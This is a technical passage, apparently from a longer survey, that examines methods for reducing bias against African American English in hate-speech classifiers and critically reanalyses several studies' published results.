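For example, if a phrase appears in nine offensive tweets and one neutral tweet, its bias towards "offensive" is 9/10, or 0.9. Setting α = 8 on the neutral tweet makes it count nine times, which lowers the bias to 9/18, or 0.5. If the classifier uses only this phrase, it settles on a 50% probability of "offensive", because at that probability the nine offensive tweets push the score up by 0.5 each, or 4.5 in total, and the neutral tweet pushes it down by 9 × 0.5, also 4.5.

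The penalty can stop the weights short of that. For this one phrase, the software minimises 9/(10 + α) + λα. If λ is 0.05, the minimum is at α = 3.4, which leaves a bias of 0.67. If λ is 0.09 or more, the neutral tweet gets no extra weight.

Real tweets contain many phrases but have only one weight each, so the weights are always a compromise among phrases. If the neutral tweet also contains "the store", for example, that phrase becomes strongly linked to "neutral" too.

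The formula also pushes toward an even split between classes, regardless of how common each class is. Since 77% of the tweets in the Davidson dataset are offensive, even a phrase like "last night" would typically have a bias of around 0.77. The method reduces that bias too, by adding weight to hateful and harmless tweets that contain the phrase. It therefore makes the rarer classes count for more across the whole dataset, as well as targeting suspicious phrases.

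### When counterexamples are rare or mislabelled

Reweighting can only amplify counterexamples that already exist in the training data. If all ten tweets with a phrase are labelled offensive, the bias is 1 whatever the weights are. If only one of 100 tweets with a phrase is neutral, it needs 99 times the weight of each of the others to balance them. BERT can then lower its loss by learning a feature peculiar to that tweet, such as a name, while the phrase's association with "offensive" stays mostly intact.

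Harmless tweets are almost as rare among the AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset, and variant dialect spellings divide them among even more phrases. Mozafari and colleagues list the most common phrases in their AAE test tweets, and "talking bout" and "talkin bout" are both near the top, with almost equal counts. The weighting formula treats them as unrelated phrases, so a harmless tweet with one spelling does not count toward the other.

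Wrong labels cause a different kind of failure. If all ten tweets in the example are harmless and annotators mislabelled nine of them, weighting lowers the classifier's probability of "offensive" from 90% to 50%, when it should be close to zero. If the nine offensive labels are right and the neutral one is wrong, weighting makes the mislabelled tweet count nine times as much, and the probability falls to 50% for a phrase that really is abusive.

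### Results on AAE and white-aligned tweets

Mozafari and colleagues used the Davidson dataset and a merged version of the two Waseem datasets, which has 19,697 tweets, 11% of them labelled racism and 21% sexism. They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset with and without weighting the training examples. To test for bias, they drew 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from the collections Davidson and colleagues had used to audit word-count classifiers.

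The percentages below are the average probabilities that BERT assigned to each class, not the shares of tweets it flagged, although the ratio is calculated the same way. An average of 5% could mean that BERT assigned a probability near 100% to one tweet in 20 and near 0% to the rest, or about 5% to every tweet.

| Class | AAE, before | White-aligned, before | Ratio, before | AAE, after | White-aligned, after | Ratio, after |
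|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem: racism | 4.9% | 0.5% | 10.59 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.73 |
| Waseem: sexism | 16.2% | 5.5% | 2.92 | 23.5% | 9.2% | 2.56 |
| Davidson: hate | 5.8% | 2.6% | 2.23 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 1.38 |
| Davidson: offensive | 36.0% | 14.3% | 2.52 | 19.3% | 10.6% | 1.82 |

All four ratios fell, and for the Davidson dataset this is a real improvement. The average probability of either toxic class fell from 41.8% to 23.6% for AAE tweets and from 16.9% to 13.7% for white-aligned ones, which narrowed the gap from 24.9 to 9.9 percentage points.

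Some of this improvement came from the classifier becoming less likely to label tweets "offensive" in both groups. The "offensive" probability fell by about a quarter for white-aligned tweets. The same relative drop for AAE would have taken it from 36.0% to 26.7%, so this general decrease could account for just over half of the improvement for AAE.

The Waseem results are worse than they look from the ratios. Reweighting raised the average probability of "sexism" for both groups and widened the gap between them from 10.7 to 14.3 percentage points. The original classifier would have been better for people who write in AAE, because reweighting raised the average combined probability of the two toxic classes for AAE tweets from 21.1% to 26.3%.

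Balancing phrases evenly across the classes probably explains the increase. In the merged Waseem data, 68% of tweets are labelled "neither", so most ordinary phrases are biased towards that class. To balance them, the method has to add weight to racist and sexist tweets, which makes the classifier more likely to predict those classes. In the Davidson data the largest class is "offensive", so the same rule adds weight to harmless tweets. If that is right, the method's success depends partly on which class is most common.

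None of the 20,000 tweets had toxicity labels, so the test can't show whether the reweighted classifiers became better at judging AAE or just missed more abuse. Mozafari and colleagues also tried four ways of attaching an output layer to BERT and reported the one that reduced bias the most. Picking the best of several results tends to overstate how well a method works.

### Problems in the published tables

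*Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media*, published in PLOS ONE, describes some results in ways that don't match its tables. It says the racism ratio fell by "6.8 times", but 6.8 is roughly the difference between the old and new ratios (10.593 − 3.726). The old ratio is 2.8 times the new one. The reductions of "0.85 times" for hate and 0.70 for "offensive" are also differences.

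The discussion also describes AAE tweets as less likely to be classed as sexist after reweighting, but the table shows the probability rising from 0.162 to 0.235. The table may be misprinted, since its headings for the reweighted results use the symbol for AAE tweets in both columns. But the printed ratio of 2.56 fits the printed probabilities, so the error is probably in the discussion.

The significance tests have a more puzzling error. For hate after reweighting, the table gives a t value of 1.815 and marks the difference as significant at p < 0.001, but with large samples that t value corresponds to a p of about 0.07. The t value is also too low for the sample size. Numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), which is 0.041 for the AAE tweets and 0.030 for the white-aligned ones. With 10,000 tweets per group, the standard error of the difference is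 therefore at most √(0.071/10,000), or 0.0027. The averages differ by 0.012, so t has to be at least 4.5.

Four of the other seven t values in the table are also impossibly low for groups of 10,000. All five would be possible with about 1,500 tweets per group, but then the remaining difference for hate might not be significant. None of this changes the ratios, which are the relevant result here, but it suggests that nobody checked the table carefully.

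F1 on the original test sets fell from 81 to 78 for the Waseem data and from 91 to 86 for the Davidson data. Mozafari and colleagues point out that we should expect some loss, because the test sets have the same skew as the training data.

The paper calls these scores macro averages, but they are probably weighted by class size. It gives full prediction counts for another version of the classifier, which has a reported F1 of 92 on the Davidson dataset. Those counts produce a macro F1 of 75 and a size-weighted F1 of 92. On the Waseem dataset, the reported F1 of 88 also matches the size-weighted figure, while the macro F1 is 82.

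Only 6% of the tweets in the Davidson dataset are labelled hate, so an F1 score weighted by class size hardly reflects performance on that class. The version with published counts identified 42 of the 142 hateful test tweets and classified 90 of the other 100 as offensive. Reweighting could have greatly improved or worsened this result without changing the reported F1 by more than a few points.

### Whether pretraining adds bias

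The racism ratio of 10.59 is surprising because Davidson and colleagues' word-count classifiers showed no such bias on the same two datasets. The table compares the ratios from their audit with BERT's before reweighting. The word-count column has two figures each for racism and sexism because Davidson and colleagues kept the Waseem datasets separate.

| Class | Word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem: racism | 0.505 and 1.001 | 10.59 |
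| Waseem: sexism | 1.72 and 1.99 | 2.92 |
| Davidson: hate | 2.57 | 2.23 |
| Davidson: offensive | 2.65 | 2.52 |

Mozafari and colleagues suggest that the extra bias comes from BERT's pretraining. They found that most of the AAE tweets BERT classed as racist contained words such as the N-word. That word rarely appears in the Waseem data, so a word-count classifier has almost no basis for weighting it. But BERT has already learned a vector for it from books and Wikipedia, where it presumably occurs near other language about race and racism. Fine-tuning on insults against Muslims could therefore raise the word's racism score, even though annotators rarely or never labelled it.

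This is plausible, but pretraining is not the only difference in the comparison. BERT is a different kind of model from the word-count classifiers, and Mozafari and colleagues merged the two datasets before training it. The word-count ratios compare shares of tweets assigned to each class, while the BERT ratios compare average probabilities. The word-count classifiers also labeled very few tweets racist, which makes their racism ratios less reliable. A proper test would require training the same network on the same tweets from random starting values instead of pretrained ones.

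Schuster and colleagues ran a test of this kind in fact-checking, though with a smaller network and pretrained word vectors instead of BERT. Their classifier, judging claims without evidence, scored 57.3% with pretrained vectors and 54.1% with random ones, so most of the shortcut came from the dataset. A newer result suggests that bias can instead come from earlier training. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 large language models rated text in AAE as more toxic than text in standard English. These models had learned the association before anyone gave them a hate-speech dataset, but their developers train them in several stages, so pretraining may not be the only source.

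In the Davidson rows, BERT's ratios are slightly lower than those of the word-count classifiers, which is the best reason to doubt that pretraining adds bias everywhere. The N-word and other AAE vocabulary are common in that dataset, so both kinds of classifier can learn how annotators treated them. The most likely explanation is that pretraining matters most for words that are rare in the labelled data.

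Reweighting cut the average racism probability for AAE tweets from 4.9% to 2.8%, so the fine-tuning data must have had some influence. But a ratio of 3.73 remained, and Mozafari and colleagues suspect that BERT's general knowledge accounts for some of the remaining bias. If so, phrase weighting is a poor remedy for that part, because its formula includes only phrases that occur in the training set.

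### Weighting by dialect and label

Instead of balancing thousands of phrases, engineers can balance four groups of tweets: toxic AAE, harmless AAE, toxic white-aligned and harmless white-aligned. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, describe several ways to do this. For two dialects, one of them gives each tweet the weight

weight = n_y / (2 × n_gy)

where n_y is the number of tweets with the same label and n_gy is the number with the same label and the same dialect. The table applies this to the Davidson dataset, using the rounded shares that Halevy and colleagues found and counting all tweets not classed as AAE as one group.

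| Group | Tweets | Weight of each tweet |
|---|---|---|
| AAE, toxic | 4,780 | 2.17 |
| AAE, harmless | 98 | 20.8 |
| Other, toxic | 15,920 | 0.65 |
| Other, harmless | 3,980 | 0.51 |

With these weights, toxic tweets make up 83.5% of the total weight in each dialect, so dialect no longer predicts the label. But 98 tweets carry half the weight of all the tweets labeled harmless. If one of them is abuse that the annotators missed, it counts as much as 41 harmless tweets from the other dialect.

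The weights have to depend on the label as well as the dialect. Giving all AAE tweets more weight would still teach the model that 98% of them are toxic. Han and colleagues saw something similar when they trained classifiers to predict people's professions from short biographies. Balancing men and women without regard to profession reduced the gender gap in true positive rates only from 16.0 points to 15.6. Balancing them within each profession reduced it to 9.7, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4%.

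Han and colleagues' other test did involve AAE, but the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones. The 100,000 training tweets in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) were 40% happy AAE, 10% happy white-aligned, 10% sad AAE and 40% sad white-aligned. The formula gives the rarer combinations four times the weight of the others. Balancing reduced the gap in true positive rates from 31.0 points to 21.5 and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. Accuracy could rise because the test set lacked the training set's skew, so using dialect as a shortcut didn't help a classifier.

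Reweighting also worked well when *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) varied the mix of these tweets. In one experiment, 90% of happy tweets were in AAE and 90% of sad ones were white-aligned, while the share of happy tweets ranged from 10% to 90%. Reweighting was consistently one of the two most accurate methods.

These conditions are much easier than those in hate-speech detection. The sentiment labels come from the emoji that users put in their own tweets, so no annotator had to interpret the dialect. The smallest group had 10,000 tweets, about 100 times as many as the harmless AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset. In both studies, balancing corrected a skew in how tweets were selected, and neither tested what happens when the labels themselves are unfair.

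The evidence from hate-speech data is less encouraging. *Differential Tweetment* (2021) tested two methods. One was preferential sampling, which is related to reweighting but changes how often tweets appear in the training data instead of weighting them. The other tries to hide dialect from the classifier. The methods often reduced bias against AAE with little loss of accuracy, but the effects varied widely between datasets.

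In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, written in 2020, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) balanced the Founta dataset by dropping white-aligned tweets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two training sets with equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets; only the second also had the same mix of labels in each dialect. Equalising the labels did not help by itself. The share of tweets wrongly called abusive rose from 8.9% to 10.7% for AAE tweets and from 4.5% to 4.9% for white-aligned tweets. Overall accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.7%.

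Dropping tweets also shrinks the training set, which reweighting would not do, so this is only indirect evidence about reweighting. But it does show that balancing the labels across dialects doesn't guarantee a balanced classifier. One reason is that the weights don't depend on the tweets' wording. If no AAE tweet labeled harmless contains the N-word, then every AAE training tweet with the word is still labeled toxic after weighting, and the classifier will still flag the word.

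Weighting by phrase addresses that problem directly if there are any harmless uses to amplify, and it needs no dialect estimator. Weighting by dialect and label has the advantage of leaving an insult's link to "toxic" largely alone when both groups use it abusively. A compromise is to weight by the label and a chosen list of words, as in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020). That study uses terms for demographic groups, such as "gay", and weights each text by

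p(label) / p(label | the identity terms in the text)

A harmless text gets more weight when texts with the same terms are usually toxic. For dialect, someone would have to list the words, and the bias against any word missing from the list would remain.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of reweighting on related problems show side effects that earlier papers didn't measure. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) trained several kinds of classifier on data in which two groups differed in size and in how common the positive label was. Reweighting almost always made a classifier miss more positives in the group that had more of them, and fewer in the other group. Overall accuracy didn't reveal this shift, since it changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition.

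In one case, reweighting widened the gap between the two groups in how often a decision tree missed positives, from 0.3 to 4.3 points, and reversed its direction. AAE tweets are labelled toxic more often than other tweets in the usual datasets, so the same pattern would mean that a classifier misses more of the AAE tweets labelled toxic, including some real abuse.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) examined comments that mention any of eight identities, including "black" and "white". This differs from dialect bias because it depends on what a comment is about. Reweighting made the classifier better at scoring harmless comments about each identity below toxic comments about other things. For every identity with enough data to measure, however, the classifier became worse at scoring toxic comments about that identity above harmless comments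 about other things. Overall AUC fell by 0.008 to 0.019.

Reweighting did more harm to calibration, which measures whether a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right. If a classifier gives 100 comments a 70% probability of being toxic, about 70 of them should be toxic. After reweighting, the average calibration error for comments mentioning "black" was about 0.23 higher than for comments without an identity term, roughly three times the difference for the ordinary classifier.

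Reweighting inherently produces such errors. In the example with ten tweets, nine were labeled offensive, but weighting lowered the classifier's probability to 50%. If the nine labels are correct, that probability is too low. A platform that flags every post above a fixed threshold would then apply different standards to different groups of posts and would have to reset its thresholds after reweighting.

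An alternative is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. In the same study, group DRO removed the calibration differences between identities, but only by making the probabilities about equally poor for all comments. Its average error for comments without an identity term was 0.118, compared with 0.025 after reweighting.

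*Not Safe for All* (2026) applies these ideas to dialect, in filters that block unsafe requests to image generators. It compares ordinary training with two alternatives. One draws equal numbers of examples from each dialect for every training step, and the other combines this sampling with group DRO. This separates the effect of the sampling from the effect of the loss, whereas earlier studies often changed both at once. The study also trains on a fully balanced dataset as a best case, but describes such data as practically impossible to collect for marginalised dialects. The few available examples can still be sampled more often, but as with giving them a larger weight, the classifier sees no new ways of using the dialect.

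## Hiding or modelling dialect during training

Reweighting changes how much each tweet counts, but the encoder can still pick up dialect and the classifier can still use it. Two other methods use dialect labels to change what the encoder learns. Adversarial training tries to remove dialect from the encoder's output so that the toxicity classifier cannot use it. Multitask training teaches the encoder to recognise dialect, in the hope that the classifier will then distinguish dialect words from insults.

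### Removing dialect from the encoder's output

Xia and colleagues built a system with three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into a vector, and a toxicity classifier predicts the tweet's label from that vector. A second small network, the adversary, uses the same vector to predict whether the tweet is AAE. The dialect labels come from the dialect estimator.

Training has two phases. In the first, the researchers train the encoder and the toxicity classifier in the ordinary way and keep the best version. Its vectors contain whatever helps to predict the labels, including signs of dialect. In the second phase, they alternate between two steps for ten rounds:

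- They train the adversary to predict dialect from the encoder's current vectors.
- They train the encoder and the toxicity classifier to minimise a combined loss.

The combined loss is

α × L(toxicity prediction, label) + (1 − α) × L(dialect prediction, 0.5)

where L is cross-entropy. The second term is lowest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% probability of being AAE, which is no better than a coin toss. If the adversary gives a tweet a 90% probability, the dialect loss is −0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1, or 1.20. At 50% it is 0.69, the minimum.

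Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so the dialect term has 19 times the weight of the toxicity term. Suppose that hiding this tweet's dialect also cuts the probability of the correct toxicity label from 0.9 to 0.5. The weighted toxicity loss rises by only 0.03, while the weighted dialect loss falls by 0.49, so the change lowers the total loss. Once the adversary's predictions are close to 50%, hiding dialect more fully can lower the loss only slightly, and the toxicity labels matter again.

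The system overfitted when α was large, and its toxicity accuracy on validation data dropped sharply. When α was close to zero, accuracy fell on the training data as well, presumably because the toxicity labels then had almost no influence.

### Results on the Founta and Davidson datasets

The table gives false positive rates (FPRs) for AAE tweets. The separate corpus is the sample of 20,000 AAE tweets that Xia and colleagues treated as harmless.

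| Training data and test tweets | Abusive or offensive, before | After | Hate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta: its own AAE test tweets | 20.94% | 17.69% | 3.23% | 2.60% |
| Founta: separate AAE corpus | 16.44% | 14.29% | 5.03% | 4.52% |
| Davidson: its own AAE test tweets | 38.27% | 42.59% | 0.70% | 2.06% |
| Davidson: separate AAE corpus | 23.68% | 24.34% | 0.28% | 0.83% |

On the Founta dataset, adversarial training brought a modest improvement, removing about a seventh of the wrong "abusive" flags. Accuracy fell slightly, from 81.18% to 80.27%, and macro F1 rose from 66.15 to 66.80. However, the paper doesn't report false positive rates for white-aligned tweets, so the gap between the dialects may have shrunk by less than the drop in wrong flags, or not at all.

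The method raised the FPR on the Davidson dataset. Xia and colleagues blame the test set, where annotators had called 97% of the AAE tweets toxic, leaving only 49 on which the method could improve. This is a fair objection to the 42.59% figure, but it doesn't explain why the FPR also rose slightly across 20,000 tweets in the separate corpus. The shortage of harmless AAE tweets probably affected training as well as testing.

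The method also removed only part of the dialect signal. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points during training. When training continued past six passes on the Davidson data or eight on the Founta data, toxicity accuracy collapsed. Using several adversaries hid more of the dialect but didn't reliably lower the false positive rate.

Some conflict between the two goals is unavoidable. If the vectors contained no trace of dialect, any classifier that used them would flag both dialects at the same rate. This is called demographic parity, and it is incompatible with matching the labels, because AAE is labelled toxic far more often.

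### Tests on pretrained encoders

Xia and colleagues used a BiLSTM encoder, a recurrent network that processes a sentence in both directions, rather than a pretrained transformer like BERT. A pretrained transformer has already learned much more about how words occur together, so it may have many more ways to represent dialect.

Iftimie and Zinn tried the same method on RoBERTa with the Founta dataset. They also tried gradient reversal, which trains everything at once. The adversary learns to predict dialect, but the software flips the sign of its training signal before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder changes in a way that makes the adversary worse at predicting dialect.

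On the first of their two training sets, which kept the original label skew, neither method helped. The share of AAE tweets wrongly called abusive was 8.9% before, 8.7% with Xia and colleagues' method and 8.9% with gradient reversal. The results looked better once both dialects had the same mix of labels:

| Share of all tweets in the group | Before | Xia and colleagues' method | Gradient reversal |
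|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, wrongly called abusive | 10.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| AAE, wrongly called hateful | 1.5% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| White-aligned, wrongly called abusive | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| White-aligned, wrongly called hateful | 2.3% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

Iftimie and Zinn conclude that the methods can reduce the disparity if the training set is built carefully. But as wrong "abusive" labels on AAE tweets fell, there was a similar rise in wrong "hateful" labels, which are arguably worse for the tweet's author. When the researchers merged the two classes, the share of AAE tweets wrongly called toxic barely changed, from 6.2% to 6.5% with one method and 6.1% with the other. Overall accuracy in the four-class test fell from 77.7% to 77.0% and 74.9%, respectively.

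Their dialect results also show how an adversary can give a false impression of success. On the first training set, the adversary's average recall over the two dialects was 28% with Xia and colleagues' method and 26% with gradient reversal, while random guessing would score 50%. Reversing the adversary's answers would raise these figures to 72% and 74%, so the encoder's vectors still separated the dialects.

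A better check is to train a fresh network on the finished vectors and see how well it predicts dialect. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, by Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), did this with BERT and about 62,000 Founta tweets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Method | Toxicity accuracy | Dialect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.83% | 95.87% |
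| Adversarial fine-tuning | 84.15% | 72.95% |
| Removable adversarial module | 84.76% | 73.54% |
| Linear projection | 71.63% | 69.87% |

Kumar and colleagues proposed a removable module, a set of small added networks that engineers can switch off to restore the original classifier. Adversarial training hid about half of the recoverable dialect signal and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Linear projection, which repeatedly deletes the vector directions that predict dialect, hid slightly more but lowered accuracy by 13 points. The paper doesn't report false positive rates by dialect, so readers can't tell whether harmless AAE tweets were wrongly flagged less often.

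Okpala, Cheng and colleagues, in *AAEBERT*, tested adversarial training on three pretrained encoders and eight datasets. They first trained a version of BERT on 1.3 million AAE tweets, which took nine days, and used it to label dialect and to give the adversary a second vector for each tweet. They then compared average class probabilities for 999 black-aligned and 999 white-aligned tweets. The flag-rate ratios fell almost everywhere, most strikingly for BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on tweets:

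| BERTweet classifier | AAE, before | White-aligned, before | Ratio | AAE, after | White-aligned, after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: offensive | 47.6% | 17.9% | 2.65 | 74.4% | 68.2% | 1.09 |
| Founta: abusive | 30.2% | 14.8% | 2.05 | 21.5% | 19.9% | 1.08 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 9.1% | 7.9% | 1.14 | 23.8% | 23.5% | 1.01 |

In the Founta row, AAE tweets are flagged less often, as one would hope, although part of the improvement in the ratio comes from flagging white-aligned tweets more often. The other two rows are alarming. In the Davidson data, 77% of the tweets are labelled offensive, and in the Golbeck data about 24% are labelled harassment. After training, the classifiers' averages for both dialects are close to those shares, as would happen if the classifiers had mostly stopped distinguishing between tweets and were giving each one the dataset's average. The ratio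 would then be almost perfect even though the classifiers were almost useless for detecting offensive tweets or harassment.

Okpala and colleagues report that performance dropped once the weight on the adversary reached 0.5, and they used a weight of 1 for these results. They don't publish the accuracy of the debiased classifiers, so it is hard to check whether performance dropped here too. Their loss also subtracts the adversary's loss instead of aiming for chance-level (50%) predictions from the adversary. It therefore has no lower bound, and training can keep reducing it by making the adversary more confidently wrong, even if this worsens toxicity classification.

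Newer concept-erasure methods transform the encoder's vectors so that other networks can't recover a chosen attribute, even from complicated patterns. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) both test this on tweets labelled by race and sentiment. In the 2026 paper's BERT results, the new method kept about 69% sentiment accuracy when the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions was around 0.03. An earlier erasure method kept about 60%, or 67% if it also used the sentiment labels. The trade-off is improving, but recognising a happy tweet is much easier than recognising a reclaimed slur. The 2025 paper's version of the dataset is also balanced by race and sentiment, unlike any of the hate-speech collections.

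### Training the encoder to recognise dialect

In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) took the opposite approach. They expected that an encoder that represented AAE better would be less likely to treat it as a sign of offence.

Their system has one shared encoder, DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and a separate output layer for each task. One of these layers predicts whether a post is AAE. The system trains on the tasks in turn, and each task's loss updates both that task's output layer and the encoder. When the system processes a new post, it runs only the output layer for the relevant task. Nobody has to label the post's dialect, but the encoder's vector may contain information about it.

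The posts come from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, about 45,000 posts from online communities. Annotators labelled five aspects of each post:

- whether it is offensive
- whether the offence is intentional
- whether it is lewd
- whether it targets a social group
- whether the author belongs to that group

The corpus has no dialect labels, so Spliethöver and colleagues trained another DeBERTa on Blodgett and colleagues' tweets to add them. In a balanced test, this classifier outperformed the original estimator, finding 74% of AAE tweets where the estimator found 64%, but it also labelled 19% of the other tweets as AAE. It labelled about 11% of the corpus as AAE, and some of those posts are probably informal English rather than AAE.

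The researchers compared four systems, trained on either one aspect or all five, with and without the dialect task. Each cell below shows macro F1 for AAE posts first, then for all other posts.

| Aspect | One aspect | One aspect and dialect | Five aspects | Five aspects and dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.787 / 0.854 | 0.808 / 0.851 | 0.816 / 0.860 | 0.806 / 0.856 |
| Intentional | 0.786 / 0.854 | 0.790 / 0.853 | 0.784 / 0.856 | 0.783 / 0.855 |
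| Lewd | 0.842 / 0.861 | 0.836 / 0.869 | 0.840 / 0.870 | 0.846 / 0.865 |
| Targets a group | 0.755 / 0.863 | 0.760 / 0.867 | 0.756 / 0.867 | 0.749 / 0.867 |
| Author in group | 0.482 / 0.497 | 0.550 / 0.530 | 0.630 / 0.569 | 0.639 / 0.553 |

Adding the dialect task to a classifier for offensiveness raised its F1 on AAE by 2.1 points and lowered its F1 on other posts by 0.3 points. Its FPR on AAE fell from 37.2% to 35.4%, and it also caught slightly more of the offensive AAE posts, so the improvement didn't come from flagging less. For other posts, the FPR was about 19% with and without the dialect task.

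However, training on all five aspects without the dialect task worked better, with an FPR of 33.1% on AAE. Adding dialect to that system raised the rate to 35.3%. The test set has 191 inoffensive AAE posts, so the dialect task prevented between three and four false positives in the first case and added about four in the second. The paper describes the full system as having the biggest effect on fairness, but for offensiveness the system without dialect does better in the paper's own figures.

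Learning to answer related questions together may help because the answers constrain each other. For example, a post can't be intentionally offensive without being offensive. The single-aspect classifiers labelled posts as intentionally offensive but not offensive 59 times, while the five-aspect systems never did.

The last row of the table matters most for reclaimed words. A classifier trained only on whether the author belongs to the targeted group answered "no" every time. With the dialect task, it identified some posts by group members, and with all five aspects it identified more, but still only about 30% of those in AAE. Spliethöver and colleagues describe two posts containing the "-a" form of the N-word that only the systems with the dialect task correctly attributed to a group member. They also found posts containing the word that annotators considered harmless but all four systems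 classified as offensive.

### Whether a classifier should use dialect

Kumar and colleagues describe adversarial training as "fairness through blindness". A classifier can't penalise people for a dialect it can't detect, but it may then misread words whose meaning depends on dialect.

For example, a word that AAE speakers have reclaimed might appear in 100 AAE posts, 20 of them toxic, and in 100 posts in white-aligned English, 80 of them toxic. A classifier that uses only the word would give all 200 posts a 50% probability of being toxic. A classifier that also uses dialect would give the AAE posts 20% and the others 80%, which is much more accurate for both dialects.

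Now suppose annotators misread the AAE posts and label 90 of them toxic. Without dialect information, the classifier gives every post an 85% probability of being toxic. With it, the probability is 90% for the AAE posts and 80% for the others. The information that protected AAE speakers before now raises the predicted toxicity of their posts, which are mostly harmless. The multitask loss doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the encoder for representing dialect and the classifier for matching the labels.

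The argument depends largely on who labelled the data. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, about 62% of the AAE training posts are labelled offensive, compared with 52% of other posts, so a classifier gains little by relying on dialect. In Xia and colleagues' Davidson test data, only about 3% of AAE tweets are labelled harmless, so a dialect-aware classifier trained on the Davidson dataset could learn that AAE is practically always toxic. Spliethöver and colleagues' results are therefore not evidence that their method would work on that dataset.

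People seem to judge AAE better when they have some information about the author. Sap and colleagues' annotators rated AAE tweets as less offensive after seeing the probable dialect. Spelling can matter too. A Black annotator interviewed by Chance and colleagues stressed the difference between the "-er" and "-a" forms of the N-word. Because the "-a" form is a marker of AAE, training an encoder to hide dialect may blur that difference.

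Dialect does not establish that an author belongs to a group, since a hostile outsider can imitate it. Predicting the author's race directly would be more relevant to reclaimed words but much more dangerous. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve hate-speech detection, because it would support surveillance. Multitask training comes closer to predicting identity than its designers may intend, because it produces a working dialect detector. Engineers can delete the dialect output layer after training, but the encoder still contains information about dialect.

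Telling a model to assume that a post's author belongs to the group isn't reliable either. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tried this with older language models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 300 posts with reclaimed or hateful slurs, using a prompt that also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and fell for two.

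One of the four was ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, which can't explain its decisions but accepts a written policy. After Chance and Chang added to the policy that reclaimed language is allowed, the model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They attribute the gain in F1 to lower scores overall, not to better interpretation of the posts. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the model distinguished the two kinds slightly better, but the change would also let more real abuse through.

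A possible compromise is to penalise a model for scoring two versions of the same message differently. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes models to give identical scores to paired tweets in AAE and standard English. The scores rate the author's character traits, but the same idea applies to toxicity. The encoder can keep information about dialect as long as dialect doesn't change the score when the meaning is the same. Writing the pairs would be the difficult part for toxicity. A friendly use of the N-word has no exact equivalent in white-aligned English, and changing only the grammar around it would teach the model to ignore the context that makes it friendly.

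## Penalising biased predictions and adding a classifier for African American English

Adversarial training changes the vectors inside a classifier. Engineers can also target its predictions, either by adding a penalty to the training loss when predictions follow an unfair pattern or by having a second classifier check some of the flagged posts. Halevy and colleagues tested both approaches on BERT, comparing two existing penalties, explanation regularisation and MinDiff, with their own system, which adds a classifier trained on AAE.

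### Limiting the influence of chosen words

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) designed explanation regularisation for words that name groups, such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black". Sabadin and colleagues note that such words can become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training posts. For example, Kennedy and colleagues' BERT classifier flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa as hate speech.

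The method needs a list of words. When a training post contains one of them, the software hides the word, runs the post through the classifier again and records how much the score changes:

φ(w) = s(post) − s(post with w hidden)

where s is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate". The loss becomes

loss = cross-entropy + α × sum of φ(w)² over the listed words in the post

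and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose "ass" is on the list and a toxicity classifier gives "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 2.2, which means a 90% probability of being toxic. With the word hidden, the score is 0.2, so the word's influence is 2. If annotators labelled the post toxic, its cross-entropy is 0.11. With α at 0.1, the penalty is 0.40 and the total loss is 0.51. Halving the word's influence would cut the probability to 77% and raise the cross-entropy to 0.26, but the penalty would fall to 0.10 and the total loss to 0.36. Training therefore moves the classifier away from the annotators' label. That helps if the label is unfair, but the penalty would have the same effect if the word were a real insult.

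This simple version is called occlusion (OC). Its weakness is that a word's influence depends on the rest of the post. In a threat against Muslims, hiding "Muslims" removes the target, so part of the change in score reflects a real clue that the penalty discourages the classifier from using. A second version, sampling and occlusion (SOC), replaces the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model, hides the listed word in each variant and averages the changes in score. The average mostly reflects the word on its own, so the penalty interferes less with learning which combinations of words are hateful.

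Kennedy and colleagues tested both versions on 27,655 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They listed 25 words that had high weights in a word-count classifier. To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing those words and assumed that none was hateful.

| Classifier trained on Gab | Recall | F1 | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
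| BERT | 66.8% | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| BERT, listed words deleted | 60.1% | 63.4 | 10.2% |
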